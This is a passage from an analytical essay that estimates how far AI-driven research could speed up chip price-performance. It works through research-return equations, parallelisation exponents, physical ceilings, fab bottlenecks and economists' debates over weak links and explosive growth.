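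The 14% baseline is a bigger problem. Epoch AI estimates that TSMC's output of 3 nm and 5 nm wafers grew 53% in 2025, without any AI of the kind the engineer describes. The two figures cover different nodes and companies, and TSMC may have filled existing factories or converted older lines. Even so, output can evidently grow much faster than 18% a year, at least for a while, when customers spend enough. If AI raised 53% growth by the same 20–30%, output would grow 64–69% a year.

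The engineer's forecast also concerns the number of chips, not their quality. The same physical delays affect quality when an improvement needs a new node, as in the 34-month example, but they matter much less for a design that an existing line can make.

The engineer lists some developments that would count against the argument. One is ASML increasing its output from 65 machines a year to more than 200 within two years, well beyond its current plans. Others are simulations that predict yield without test wafers, and a form of lithography that avoids EUV and is easy to produce in volume.

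### Ways to shorten or avoid the slow steps

**Better simulation** would reduce the number of test wafers engineers need if it could predict the effects of a process change. Simulation already works well for digital circuits. Jalapeño's first samples were running a language model within weeks of arriving, so the checks before tape-out must have caught most of the serious mistakes. Predicting yield is much harder because yield depends on contamination, machine drift and interactions between process steps that engineers don't fully understand.

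Synopsys has announced an AI agent that simulates manufacturing processes and transistors and prepares masks, and plans to make its new agents generally available by the end of 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Synopsys debuts Autopilot platform for developing chips autonomously using AI*. The announcement includes speedups for design work but no measurement of how many test wafers the manufacturing agent could save. The announcement is therefore evidence that simulation will become easier to use, but only weak evidence that simulation will replace physical experiments.

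**Better-chosen experiments.** Even without accurate simulation, AI could help engineers learn more from each wafer. The Samsung engineer agrees that it could speed up defect analysis and the search for better machine settings. In the node example, cutting the experiments from seven rounds to four saves almost 13 months, in addition to the time saved by faster thinking. But successes like ArchAgent's come from problems where software can test each idea, so they don't show how many rounds a fab could skip.

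A fab can test more ideas at once by setting aside more wafers. Suppose engineers want to try ten settings for each of two steps. They could test the first step's settings on ten wafers, wait four months, and then test the second step's settings on ten more. Or they could test all 100 combinations in one round, using one wafer for each. At $20,000 a wafer, the second plan costs $2 million instead of $400,000 but saves four months.

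Testing every combination of ten settings for each of five process steps would take 100,000 wafers, at one per combination, and cost $2 billion. A real process has hundreds of steps. Careful statistics can reduce the number of combinations to test, but test wafers also use machines that could be making chips for sale, and TSMC's advanced lines are nearly full. Chipmakers could avoid that conflict with more test lines, but they would have to build and equip them first. Parallel tests also help least with unexpected faults, because engineers can't plan a test for a problem they don't know about.

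The evidence is best for avoiding the slow steps with designs that need no new factory. With Jalapeño, OpenAI went from nothing to a competitive chip without building a fab. Shan and colleagues tested it on several open models and found that it beat every Nvidia, AMD and Google chip they had been able to test.

Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, has said that early samples of Jalapeño roughly halve the cost of running AI models compared with a typical AI GPU. Some of that saving could come from avoiding Nvidia's profit margin, so the design itself may not be twice as good value.

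Forethought expects the AI progress that comes from the faster steps to shorten the slower ones, for instance by finding quicker ways to build fabs. This is plausible over a longer period than the engineer's two to three years, but no measurements support it. New designs also eventually need new manufacturing technology. Ho doubts that OpenAI will complete nine-month projects back to back, because the new technology won't be ready and a chip that is only 2% better isn't worth replacing a whole fleet for.

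## Projecting progress when research speeds up

If research input to computer hardware rose tenfold overnight and then kept growing at its old rate, price-performance could double 5 to 18 times over the next ten years. Most of that range comes from uncertainty about how well a much larger research force can work in parallel and how far thinking can replace physical experiments. Physical limits on chips could make the top of that range unattainable.

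The projection starts with price-performance growing 37% a year and research input growing 7.4%. All growth rates in this section are continuously compounded. The 37% lies between Davidson's 28% for GPUs up to 2022 and the 40% in Epoch AI's series for 2023–2025. Dividing 37% by 7.4% gives an r of 5. Without a jump in research, price-performance doubles 5.3 times in ten years, a 40-fold improvement.

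### A tenfold jump, worked in full

The research equation behind r also describes what happens after a jump:

growth rate of H = θ × H^(−β) × R^λ

When research input R rises tenfold, the pace of progress immediately rises by a factor of j = 10^λ, because hardware quality H hasn't changed yet. This factor is 10 if λ is 1 and about 2.5 if λ is 0.4.

As H improves, further progress gets harder and the pace falls back towards 37% a year. It reaches 37% once H^β is j times as high as it would have been without the jump, which makes H itself 10^(λ/β), or 10^r, times as high. If r is 5, hardware ends up 100,000 times better than it would have been without the jump, or 16.6 doublings ahead. So r determines how far ahead hardware eventually gets, while λ determines how much the pace jumps at first and how long hardware takes to get that far ahead.

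To find where H stands after t years, multiply both sides of the equation by βH^β. The left side becomes the yearly increase in H^β, and the right side becomes βθR^λ, which depends only on research. Before the jump, that increase is λn × H(0)^β a year, where n is the growth rate of research. After the jump it is j times as large, and it keeps growing at the rate λn. Adding up the increases gives:

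H(t)^β = H(0)^β × [1 + j(e^(λnt) − 1)]

With λ = 1, β is 0.2. After ten years, e^(λnt) is e^0.74, or 2.096, so the bracket is 1 + 10 × 1.096 = 11.96. Raising this to the power 1/β = 5 gives an improvement of about 245,000-fold, or 17.9 doublings. With λ = 0.4, β is 0.08, and the bracket after ten years is 1 + 2.51 × 0.344 = 1.865. Raising it to the power 12.5 gives an improvement of about 2,400-fold, or 11.2 doublings.

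| Case | Doublings after 1 year | After 5 years | After 10 years | Pace in year 10, relative to the old pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No jump | 0.5 | 2.7 | 5.3 | 1.0 |
| Tenfold research, λ = 0.4 | 1.3 | 6.1 | 11.2 | 1.8 |
| Tenfold research, λ = 1 | 4.1 | 12.3 | 17.9 | 1.8 |

Most of the difference between the two values of λ arises in the first few years. Hardware gains half of its eventual 16.6-doubling lead in less than four years with λ at 1, but takes about 17 years with λ at 0.4. By year 10, progress runs at 1.8 times the old pace in both cases, because the path with λ at 1 has already used up more of the easy improvements.

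A single jump in research therefore speeds up progress only temporarily. To hold price-performance growth at ten times its old rate, research would have to keep growing 74% a year instead of 7.4%. That could happen if better chips produced more research, but this projection leaves out such feedback.

The ten-year result depends less on r than on λ, so pinning down λ is more useful for forecasting the next decade. If research had been growing 12.3% a year, the same 37% hardware growth would imply an r of 3. The jump would then bring 14.0 doublings in ten years with λ at 1, and 10.3 with λ at 0.4. With λ at 0.4, lowering r from 5 to 3 removes less than one doubling, because most of the eventual gain lies more than ten years away.

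### How well researchers work in parallel

*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) uses the same equation and explains why λ is at most 1. Twice as many people working at the same time achieve less than twice as much, because they duplicate each other's work and have to coordinate. Economists call this "stepping on toes". *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) adds that the most valuable research may be especially hard to divide up.

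λ is plausibly below 1, but its value is very hard to measure. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) explains that when growth is steady, the data can identify only the ratio of λ to β. Estimating them separately requires data from periods when research grew unusually fast or slowly.

US productivity data from 1948 to 2014 show how hard it is to tell λ and β apart. The number of researchers and the level of productivity rose almost in step, with a correlation of 0.974, so for this purpose the 66 yearly data points are equivalent to only about three independent ones. The best estimate of λ was 1.33 with a standard error of 0.82, and a statistical test could not rule out a λ of zero, which would mean that research input had no effect. Chip research and chip performance have also risen together for decades, so their history is no more helpful for separating λ from β.

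Erdil and colleagues got a firmer answer from Stockfish, an open-source chess program. Its developers test changes on a shared platform called Fishtest, and the number of tests per day has risen and fallen while the program steadily improved. From 255 measurements of how efficiently successive versions use computing power, they estimated a λ of 0.39 (standard error 0.08). They caution that developers may run more tests when they expect progress, which would bias the result.

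*GATE* takes its λ of 0.4 for hardware research from this chess program. The appendix describes 0.4 as an estimate for human labour, but Erdil and colleagues measured tests as the input. The closest equivalent in chipmaking would be test wafers. The figure is therefore weak evidence about what ten times as many chip designers would achieve.

*GATE* then lowers λ from 0.4 to 0.14 by multiplying it by 0.35, a figure for how much research labour responds to extra money. Its appendix gives no source for the 0.35. On this assumption, ten times the spending buys only 10^0.35, or 2.2, times as much labour, and the immediate speed-up is 2.2^0.4, or 1.4 times. Without the adjustment, tenfold spending would speed up progress 2.5 times.

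The adjustment is reasonable for a company that spends ten times as much on a limited pool of engineers, since part of the money would go into higher wages. It doesn't suit a forecast in which AI supplies ten times the labour directly. The choice matters because the adjustment also cuts *GATE*'s r to 1.8. With the same growth rates of 37% and 7.4%, a tenfold jump in spending then raises the number of doublings in ten years from 4.9 to 6.5, before any physical limits.

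Some other estimates of λ are lower and some are higher. *Stepping on toes in the production of knowledge* (Sequeira and Neves, 2020) combines results from the economic growth literature, which vary so much that the size of the effect is hard to assess. Erdil and colleagues summarise the finding as fairly strong diminishing returns. Their own central estimates of λ for four areas of software, including computer vision and linear programming, range from 1.3 to 2.1, but the margins of error are very wide, with a 90% interval for computer vision of 0.3 to 6.

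Davidson's takeoff model uses a λ of 0.7 by default. One detailed review of the model argues that this is far too high, citing a value of about 0.2 from the study by Sequeira and Neves and 0.02–0.13 from a study of machine learning. The reviewer also expects a lot of waste in AI research in particular, because rival companies and countries pursue the same ideas in secret and a boom attracts investors who can't tell good projects from bad ones. Lowering λ from 0.7 to 0.1 delays full automation in the model from 2040 to 2045.

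| λ | Basis | Immediate speed-up from tenfold research | Doublings in ten years | Years to reach half the eventual lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No duplicated effort | 10 times | 17.9 | 4 |
| 0.7 | Davidson's default | 5.0 times | 15.3 | 7 |
| 0.4 | Stockfish | 2.5 times | 11.2 | 17 |
| 0.2 | Pooled estimate, as the reviewer cites it | 1.6 times | 8.1 | 40 |
| 0.1 | The reviewer's test value | 1.3 times | 6.7 | 86 |

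Readers of the review raised two good objections. The first is that secrecy, duplication and ill-informed investors exist in most industries, so they give no special reason to lower λ for AI. The second is that λ describes the effect of adding researchers who work in parallel. If AI instead lets each existing researcher work twice as fast, the number of researchers stays the same, and the pace of thinking should double.

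The second objection also applies to chips. A thousand AI systems working at human speed would duplicate some of each other's work, though perhaps less than people do, because they can share results instantly. A hundred systems that each work ten times as fast as a person would duplicate less. Research effort has historically grown almost entirely through hiring more people, so the historical data probably understate λ for faster AI researchers. For a forecast in which AI adds both more researchers and faster ones, 0.4 to 0.7 is a reasonable range for λ, but the evidence doesn't rule out higher or lower values.

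In the Stockfish study, dividing the growth rate of the program's efficiency by the growth rate of testing gives an r of 2.4, but the full statistical model gives 0.8. The simple division is unreliable when the inputs haven't grown steadily for long enough. The r of 5 for hardware is also a ratio of growth rates, but it rests on a much longer record, and Davidson's version uses cumulative research, which should reduce the problem. Still, a tenfold jump would take the industry far outside that record. Cunningham and colleagues list measuring returns outside steady growth as a task for future research.

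### When only the thinking increases

So far the projection has multiplied every research input by ten, including test wafers, pilot lines and measuring instruments. AI without robots would increase only the thinking. If thinking makes up 60% of research input and can replace physical work fairly easily, ten times as much thinking multiplies total research input by 10^0.6, or 4.0. With j = 4.0 and λ = 1, the formula gives 12.1 doublings in ten years.

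The next table extends this to cases where substitution is harder, with physical input still growing at 7.4% a year throughout. The second-to-last row uses an elasticity of substitution of 0.5.

| What rises tenfold | Effective research input | Doublings in ten years, λ = 1 | Doublings in ten years, λ = 0.4 | Eventual lead over the old path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All research input | 10 times | 17.9 | 11.2 | 100,000-fold |
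| Thinking, which replaces physical work fairly easily | 4.0 times | 12.1 | 8.5 | 1,000-fold |
| Thinking, which replaces physical work with difficulty | 2.2 times | 8.8 | 6.9 | 50-fold |
| Thinking, which cannot replace physical work | 1 time | 5.3 | 5.3 | None |

In the last row, the extra thinking doesn't speed up progress because engineers were already limited by the number of experiments they could run. The industry still gets its usual 5.3 doublings because the supply of wafers and instruments keeps growing. If that supply stopped growing, the industry would get only 4.0 doublings, assuming λ = 1.

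Economists have measured how easily inputs replace each other in the economy as a whole, but not in chip research. *GATE* cites elasticities of substitution of 0.45 to 0.87. If that range held for thinking and experiments, ten times the thinking would count as 2.0 to 3.6 times the research. With λ at 1, price-performance would then double 8.3 to 11.6 times in ten years. A hundred times the thinking would count as 2.1 to 10.7 times the research, which at the low end is almost no gain over ten times the thinking.

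Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report* makes a similar assumption about the economy. In its growth model, unlimited thinking raises GDP only about fourfold if technology and physical capital stay fixed. The fourfold limit comes from the model, not from measurement, but it suggests that even a forecaster who expects AI to transform the economy sees hard limits on what thinking alone can do.

Which row of the table applies probably depends on the type of research. Circuit design is close to the easy-substitution case, while raising the yield of a new node is closer to the bottom of the table.

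A low λ could partly reflect a shortage of equipment, because researchers who queue for the same machines slow each other down. Combining the Stockfish value of 0.4 with a separate deduction for physical work, as in the table's second-to-last column, may therefore count that shortage twice and make the forecast too pessimistic.

### From better designs to better computers

In the formula, hardware improves as soon as the research is done. But buyers have to wait for a chipmaker to turn the results into products, which takes from about a year to several years. If the wait is two years, buyers see two more years of ordinary progress before progress speeds up, and each improvement reaches them two years later than the formula predicts.

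| Case | Doublings after 3 years, no delay | After 3 years, two-year delay | After 10 years, no delay | After 10 years, two-year delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No jump | 1.6 | 1.6 | 5.3 | 5.3 |
| Tenfold research, λ = 0.4 | 3.8 | 2.4 | 11.2 | 10.3 |
| Tenfold research, λ = 1 | 9.0 | 5.2 | 17.9 | 17.0 |

A fixed two-year delay makes a big difference to a three-year forecast but reduces progress over ten years by less than one doubling, because the two years it removes come at the end of the period, when progress has already slowed.

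The effect is larger if engineers have to build each generation before they can start on the next. With λ at 1, price-performance at first doubles about every two months, while a fab needs up to four months to process one batch of wafers. Engineers would have to complete two doublings before seeing the first results. A design team might manage part of that in simulation, but a team that learns from finished wafers couldn't. The first-year figure of 4.1 doublings is therefore implausible for manufacturing research, whatever the value of λ. Ord similarly argues that when AI systems build their successors, the time needed to complete one generation limits how explosive progress can become.

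When the new chips go on sale, most of the world's computing still comes from old ones. Better hardware helps only as buyers install it, whereas better software can run on every existing chip. In *GATE*, 30% of existing computing power is lost each year, and new purchases add to what remains. If buyers spend the same amount every year and new chips follow the path with λ at 0.4, without any delay, new chips give 2.5 times as much computing per dollar after one year. The world's total computing power, however, has grown only 1.7-fold, compared with 1.45-fold without the jump.

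The 30% figure comes from the Titan supercomputer, whose 18,688 GPUs lasted an average of 2.8 years before failing. Replacements installed later often lasted more than three years, and in 2026 customers were still renting six-year-old A100s at rising prices, so old chips may stay in use longer than *GATE* assumes. But owners short of electricity would replace working chips sooner if new ones did far more computing per watt.

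### How much room is left

Without a ceiling, the projection soon reaches improvements that the current type of chip may be unable to deliver. Epoch AI's *Predicting GPU Performance* estimates where that type of chip will stop improving. In its model, which is based on 1,948 GPUs from 2006 to 2021, transistor size and the number of cores explain almost all of the progress in speed.

Epoch AI's model extends the trends in transistor size and number of cores until each reaches a limit. Transistors stop shrinking somewhere between about 3 nm and 0.7 nm, the lower figure being roughly the size of a silicon atom. Designers can then still fit more cores on a chip by using fewer transistors for each, until they get close to the historical minimum of about 600,000 per core. Across 1,000 simulations with different limits, the median date for reaching the limit is 2030 for transistor size and 2033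 for cores, and GPUs level off at 10^14 to 10^15 32-bit operations per second.

Progress in AI chips could continue beyond this projection. The speeds exclude tensor cores, the circuits that do most of the computation in AI. The model also leaves out chips that stack transistors in three dimensions and computers that don't use today's field-effect transistors. The dates rely on node names, which no longer measure a physical size. Epoch AI found that the names had closely followed the smallest dimension of real transistors, but it had little data on the newest type. It also cites another author's conclusion that transistor density could still improve 20- to 100-fold, depending on whether stacking works.

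Epoch AI wrongly concludes from the model that the final GPUs would perform 10^22 to 10^23 operations per dollar over three years. That is the total for a whole GPU. If the GPU cost $10,000, a dollar would buy 10^18 to 10^19 operations.

A second approach is to look at energy, since a chip that computes more has to get rid of more heat. *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) uses Epoch AI's estimate that today's technology could become about 200 times as energy-efficient, a gain of a little over two orders of magnitude.

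Davidson and colleagues use Landauer's limit to estimate the maximum efficiency of technologies beyond today's. The limit is the minimum heat a computer must release when it erases a bit of information, however well it is built. It allows at most 3 × 10^20 erasures per joule. An operation on two 8-bit numbers takes in 16 bits and returns 8, so it erases at least 8. They round this up to 10 to allow for intermediate steps, which gives a maximum of 3 × 10^19 operations per joule. They estimate that current chips perform about 10^13, which leaves room for roughly 6.5 orders of magnitude of improvement.

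The gap between current chips and Landauer's limit may be slightly larger. Nvidia's Blackwell Ultra performs 5 × 10^15 8-bit operations a second and draws up to 1,400 watts. That is 3.6 × 10^12 operations per joule, almost seven orders of magnitude below the limit. Reversible computing, which avoids erasing information, could in principle exceed it. But the limit is only an upper bound, and it may not be possible to build a chip close to it or to sell one cheaply.

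Both figures are for operations per joule, not per dollar. For now, price-performance can improve without better energy efficiency, because four years of electricity for a GB300 GPU costs only about 12% as much as the GPU itself. But even if the GPU were free, the total cost would fall less than tenfold. Any further reduction would require better energy efficiency or cheaper electricity, so the energy limits eventually constrain price-performance.

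*GATE* derives a ceiling on hardware price-performance from a limit on energy efficiency. It starts from a maximum of 5 × 10^15 operations per joule, assumes that electricity falls from ten cents to one cent per kilowatt-hour, and ignores the cost of the chips. Spreading the operations each dollar buys over ten years gives a ceiling 100,000 times the price-performance of an H100. However, this compares 4-bit operations with the H100's 16-bit operations. *GATE*'s own figure for 16-bit operations is about 3 × 10^14 per joule, which would lower the ceiling to roughly 10,000 times the H100. This correction is well within the error of two orders of magnitude in either direction that *GATE* allows for.

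### The projection with a ceiling

Under *GATE*'s rule, progress slows in proportion as the logarithmic distance to the ceiling shrinks. The results below apply this rule to the tenfold jump, assuming no delay and that all types of research input rise together. The 200-fold and million-fold ceilings come from the energy limits, assuming those limits apply directly to price-performance.

| Ceiling on further improvement | Doublings in ten years, no jump | Tenfold research, λ = 0.4 | Tenfold research, λ = 1 |
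|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.3 | 11.2 | 17.9 |
| Million-fold (near Landauer's limit) | 4.8 | 8.9 | 13.6 |
| 100,000-fold (*GATE*) | 4.7 | 8.5 | 12.7 |
| 200-fold (today's technology) | 4.0 | 6.2 | 7.6 |

With the 200-fold ceiling, λ matters much less, because even the slower path uses up most of the available improvement. A 200-fold gain is only 7.6 doublings, and with λ at 1 the industry has almost reached it by year 10.

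The gradual slowdown is an assumption, and progress might instead continue at full speed until it reaches the limit. Hardware would then become 200 times better after 2.3 years with λ at 1, or 6.4 years with λ at 0.4, compared with 14 years on the old path. Past progress gives some support to a gradual slowdown. The Stanford Emerging Technology Review reports that some of the energy costs of chips are falling more slowly than before, and that manufacturing cost per unit of area has risen.

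Either way, r can't stay at 5. At that value, a permanent tenfold rise in research would eventually put hardware five orders of magnitude ahead of the old path, which is also rising, but today's technology has room for only about two orders of magnitude of improvement in total. With λ at 1, cumulative research doubles 3.6 times during the ten-year projection. Each doubling brings five doublings of price-performance without a ceiling, an average of 3.5 with *GATE*'s ceiling, and an average of 2.1 with the 200-fold ceiling.

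Forethought expects returns to fall as chips approach their limits too, but still expects a doubling of thinking alone to more than double price-performance. The 200-fold case is only just consistent with this, because its r of 2.1 falls to about 1.3 for thinking alone if thinking is 60% of research input.

Improvement beyond 200-fold would require a different kind of hardware. The research and price records behind the r of 5 cover half a century of improving silicon transistors, so they provide little evidence of how much research it would take to replace them.

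## Adding the feedback from better chips to more research

The projections so far raised research input tenfold once and then let it grow at its old rate. If AI does the research, better chips also add to research input, because the same money pays for more AI. Progress then accelerates if each doubling of cumulative AI research brings more than one doubling of price-performance, that is, if r for the work AI does is above 1. Most estimates are above 1, but they assume that thinking can keep replacing physical experiments. Even if they are right, this feedback could take years to make much difference, because AI can only run on chips that factories have already made.

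### Why an r above 1 means acceleration

Suppose AI does all chip research on a fixed number of chips, with unchanging software. So far it has accumulated 100 units of research, and it adds 10 units a year. If r is 1, chips will be twice as good once the total reaches 200, so AI will then do 20 units a year. The next doubling takes 200 more units instead of 100, but AI works twice as fast, so both doublings take the same time.

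If r is 3, chips are eight times as good when the total reaches 200. The next doubling requires twice as much work, but research is eight times as fast, so it takes a quarter of the time. In general, each doubling of cumulative research takes 2^(1−r) times as long as the one before.

In the table, AI starts with the industry's current research input, so the first year's research equals 7.4% of all past research. The parallelisation exponent λ is 1.

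| r | First doubling of cumulative research (years) | Second doubling (years) | Third doubling (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 11.2 | 15.8 | 22.4 |
| 1 | 9.4 | 9.4 | 9.4 |
| 1.5 | 7.9 | 5.6 | 4.0 |
| 3 | 5.1 | 1.3 | 0.3 |

Even with an r above 1, how soon progress becomes fast depends on how much research input AI starts with. If it started with a tenth as much, every time in the table would be ten times as long, and the first doubling with an r of 3 would take 51 years. With ten times as much, that doubling would take six months.

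λ also affects how strongly progress accelerates. When research input rises in step with hardware quality H, the growth rate of H is proportional to H^(λ−β). An r of 3 could mean a λ of 1 and a β of 0.33, or a λ of 0.4 and a β of 0.13. Each doubling of price-performance would raise the pace of progress by 59% in the first case but only 20% in the second. By the time chips were 200 times better, roughly the room left in today's technology, progress would be 34 times as fast in the first case and four times as fast in the second, ignoring any slowdown near the limit.

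With an r of 3, the doubling times shrink so quickly that they add up to less than seven years, after which the equation gives infinitely good chips. Economists call this a singularity. Real chips would reach physical limits first, so Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill treat accelerating growth as only one part of an S-shaped curve.

### How Forethought gets from 5 to 4

Forethought's chip technology loop covers the thinking that companies such as Nvidia, TSMC and ASML do to make each chip better without adding factories. It is separate from the software loop, in which AI improves its own programs, and the chip production loop, in which robots build and run fabs. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill start with an r of about 5 for chip technology, based on the historical record, and adjust it in several steps.

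Removing the physical work lowers r from 5 to 3, on their assumption that thinking makes up 60% of research input. US spending data support this share. In 2021, labour made up 58% of research costs at makers of chipmaking machinery and about 66% at makers of semiconductors and other electronic components, according to the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics' *Domestic R&D paid for by the company and others*. These shares would give an r of 2.9 to 3.3. But labour costs include technicians' physical work, so the share for thinking alone could be lower.

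Better chips can run more copies of an AI system and also let developers train a more capable one. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill use the lower end of an earlier estimate that doubling the size of a training run doubles the AI's output per operation once or twice. Doubling chip quality then doubles AI research twice, which effectively doubles r from 3 to 6.

This is the least certain adjustment. It assumes that developers keep retraining their models as chips improve, and that a more capable AI system advances chip research as much as doubling the number of copies would. A smarter system might choose better experiments, but it would still have to wait months for the wafers. The gain could also be larger than assumed, because a single, more capable system should duplicate less work than two ordinary ones.

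Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill reduce r from 6 to 4 because returns should fall as researchers use up the easier improvements. They give no calculation for the size of the reduction. An overall r of 3 to 5, the range that recent data best support, would give 1.8 to 3 for thinking alone and 3.6 to 6 after doubling for more capable AI. Their figure of 4 is therefore reasonable if the doubling is right. Without the doubling, the same one-third reduction would take r from 3 to 2.

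They then allow for r to fall further, by an unstated amount, as chips approach physical limits, but still expect it to be comfortably above 1. The 200-fold ceiling gives an r of only about 1.3 for thinking alone, so acceleration would be weak unless more capable AI added a lot to r.

They put the chance that the chip technology loop accelerates by itself at very roughly 65%, compared with 50% for software and 80% for chip production. These estimates exclude human obstacles such as regulation. The 65% is best read as a judgement that r is probably above 1, since no statistical model produced it.

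The loops can also accelerate together when none would do so alone, because their r values add up. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill put the chance of acceleration at 75% for software and chip technology combined and 90% for all three loops. If the first two were independent, the chance that at least one would accelerate by itself would be 82.5%, which is higher than their 75% estimate for the pair. But they expect the loops to succeed or fail together to some extent, for instance because greater intelligence might do little for any research that depends on experiments.

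### How much research AI has to do

AI may not need to do all the research for progress to accelerate. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues model several linked research sectors and call growth explosive when the growth rate keeps rising.

Suppose AI does a share f of research tasks, measured by cost, and AI's tasks can substitute for people's fairly easily. Doubling chip quality doubles AI's part of the research, which raises total research input by f doublings. That produces f × r doublings of price-performance. Growth from hardware alone is therefore explosive if f × r is above 1, which requires AI to do more than 1/r of the research.

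| Sector | r | Share AI must automate for growth to explode |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware, with the historical return | 5 | 20% |
| Hardware, if thinking is 60% of research input | 3 | 33% |
| Hardware, if returns are much lower | 1.5 | 67% |
| Software | About 1 | About 100% |
| Wider economy | 0.32 | Impossible by itself |

Davidson, Halperin and colleagues use an r of 5 for hardware, which gives the 20% threshold. They assume that past returns will continue and that the only research inputs are human labour and AI. Their model does not count test wafers or pilot lines separately. If thinking makes up 60% of the input, AI has to do a third of the thinking to reach the threshold, even if the rest of the model is right.

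Engineers have long used computers to design chips, so the historical r of 5 probably includes some feedback. Dividing research spending by wages misses this feedback, because the computers in the budget also get better every year. Suppose computing made up 5% of research spending (an invented figure) and its price-performance grew 37% a year. Research input would then have grown by about 9.3% a year instead of 7.4%, r would be 4, and the threshold would rise to 25%.

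Links between sectors reduce how much automation each one needs for a singularity. In a simulation by Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, fully automating software research and automating 5% of research elsewhere leads to a singularity within six years. Multiplying each sector's r by the automated share of its research suggests why. Software contributes 1.0, hardware 0.25 and the wider economy 0.02, for a total of 1.27.

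Software accounts for most of that total, so the result depends heavily on the value of r for software. Forethought considers values from 0.5 to 2 reasonable. If r were 0.8 for software and 3 for hardware, the total would be 0.97, just too low for growth to explode through these links. The full model also has an economic loop, in which higher output pays for more research, that could still push growth over the threshold.

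### When thinking runs out of experiments

The 20% threshold assumes that more AI work on some tasks can make up for a shortage of other work. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues find that bottlenecks don't overturn their result if AI takes over further tasks quickly enough. As AI work on some tasks becomes abundant, more of it adds less to total progress, but automating new tasks makes up for this. In chip research, some of the remaining tasks are physical, so AI would need robots to do them or simulations good enough to replace them.

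A calculation for chips shows how soon bottlenecks could matter. Suppose AI does all the thinking, which starts at 60% of research input, and thinking replaces physical work only with difficulty (an elasticity of substitution of 0.5). As thinking becomes more abundant, each further 1% increase adds less to total research input. With an overall r of 5, progress accelerates only while 1% more thinking adds at least 0.2% to research input, which holds until thinking has grown sixfold relative to physical input. With an r of 3, acceleration stops after a threefold rise. If the gain from more capable AI is also counted, an r of 5 would allow acceleration to continue until thinking had risen about 13-fold.

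So the loop might speed up at first and then slow down long before chips reach physical limits. If software and the number of chips and test wafers stay fixed, chips need to be only six times better to support six times as much thinking.

The elasticity of 0.5 has some support. *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, by the economist Benjamin Jones (2025), cites estimates from hundreds of scientific and technical fields that imply about this value for the typical field. But the estimates come from differences among the people doing the research, so they are only indirect evidence about replacing experiments with thinking. The paper also argues that computers have sped up statistical calculations enormously without speeding up economics nearly as much.

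In his model, infinitely improving the machines that already do a third of research, by cost, makes progress only 2.25 times as fast. If AI also did a quarter of the tasks people do now, progress could be up to four times as fast, and if it did 90% of them, up to 225 times. Automating the last human tasks therefore speeds up progress far more than making AI better at tasks it already does.

His model also suggests a partial way around the bottleneck, because it lets research organisations change how they spend a fixed budget. If thinking takes 60% of a chip research budget and then becomes free, firms could spend the whole budget on physical work and buy 2.5 times as much of it. With unlimited thinking, each experiment would also contribute 2.5 times as much, so total research input would rise 6.25-fold. That would require suppliers to provide 2.5 times as many test wafers and tools. If the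 supply of physical work stayed fixed, research input would rise only 2.5-fold.

### Weak links in the economy

Charles Jones, whose 1995 equation underlies the estimates of r, is now one of the main economists arguing that bottlenecks will slow AI's effects. In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) call the slowest tasks in production "weak links". They use an elasticity of 0.3, which makes tasks even harder to substitute than in Benjamin Jones's example. With that elasticity, output would rise by less than a fifth if AI became infinitely good at tasks that make up a third of the economy.

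They note that computing power has increased enormously since 2000, yet the share of US business income that pays for computers has fallen from about 4.3% to 3.0%, as one would expect if cheap computing can't easily replace other inputs. In their simulations, annual economic growth reaches only 2.5% by 2075 if AI continues past patterns. If the whole economy instead improves as fast as the computer industry, incomes become infinite around 2060, but only after machines have taken over the last weak links. Charles Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, similarly expects large gains only once the vast majority of weak links are gone.

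These results are for the whole economy, so they are most relevant to chips when the feedback loop relies on economic growth to pay for more research, or on other industries to supply energy, chemicals and machines. A chip company can make large gains from research without automating restaurants or hospitals.

Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, objects that Jones and Tonetti's model treats all ideas alike. The model has no separate loop in which AI improves AI, no digital workers and no way for researchers to concentrate on the worst bottleneck. The last point is a good one for chips, because if test wafers held up progress, companies would have a strong reason to direct AI at simulation and yield. They might not succeed, though, since yield is so hard to predict without wafers. Coey also acknowledges that suggesting changes to a model is much easier than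 building a better one.

In *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), Bayesian Investor mainly disputes the timing. Bayesian Investor expects automation to come sooner, and therefore expects economic growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, compared with 13% in Charles Jones's fastest scenario. The post also predicts that the remaining weak links will be in areas such as energy rather than in human labour. If so, chip design would benefit more than chip manufacturing, which would still need electricity, machines and materials.

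### Doubts about the research equation

All these estimates of r assume that progress gets harder as technology advances. Economists call models built on this assumption semi-endogenous. Trammell's *Second-wave endogenous growth models and automation* describes a rival school, which holds that a constant research effort can keep improving a product at a steady rate. In the school's models, total research grows mainly because a larger population develops more products, so the effort per product stays the same.

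Bloom and colleagues tried to settle the matter by measuring individual products, including chips. Aghion and other economists reply in a 2025 paper, which Trammell cites, that firms may replace a product with a new one when it becomes too hard to improve. This objection seems weaker for chips than for most goods, because the industry has kept improving the same basic device for half a century. It could still explain part of the 18-fold rise in chip research, because some of that research went into new kinds of chips for phones, cars and other uses.

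If the rival school is right, the effect of automation could be smaller or larger than r suggests. Trammell considers it plausible that no research team, however large or brilliant, could improve a given product beyond some maximum rate. Better chips would then speed up chip improvement only up to that rate. Alternatively, companies may have wasted huge amounts of research by spreading it over too many products, and well-coordinated AI researchers could achieve very fast growth by concentrating on a few. Trammell thinks this much less likely, because any country or large firm could have tried it already.

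*The Extreme Inefficiency of the Schumpeterian Solution to Scale Effects* (2026) supports the semi-endogenous school with a similar argument. In standard versions of the rival models, permanently cutting the variety of goods to early modern levels would be worth as much as a roughly hundredfold rise in consumption. That is hard to believe, so the growing number of products is probably not the main reason more research hasn't brought faster growth. Trammell's best guess is that increasing difficulty explains most, but not all, of the fall in research productivity.

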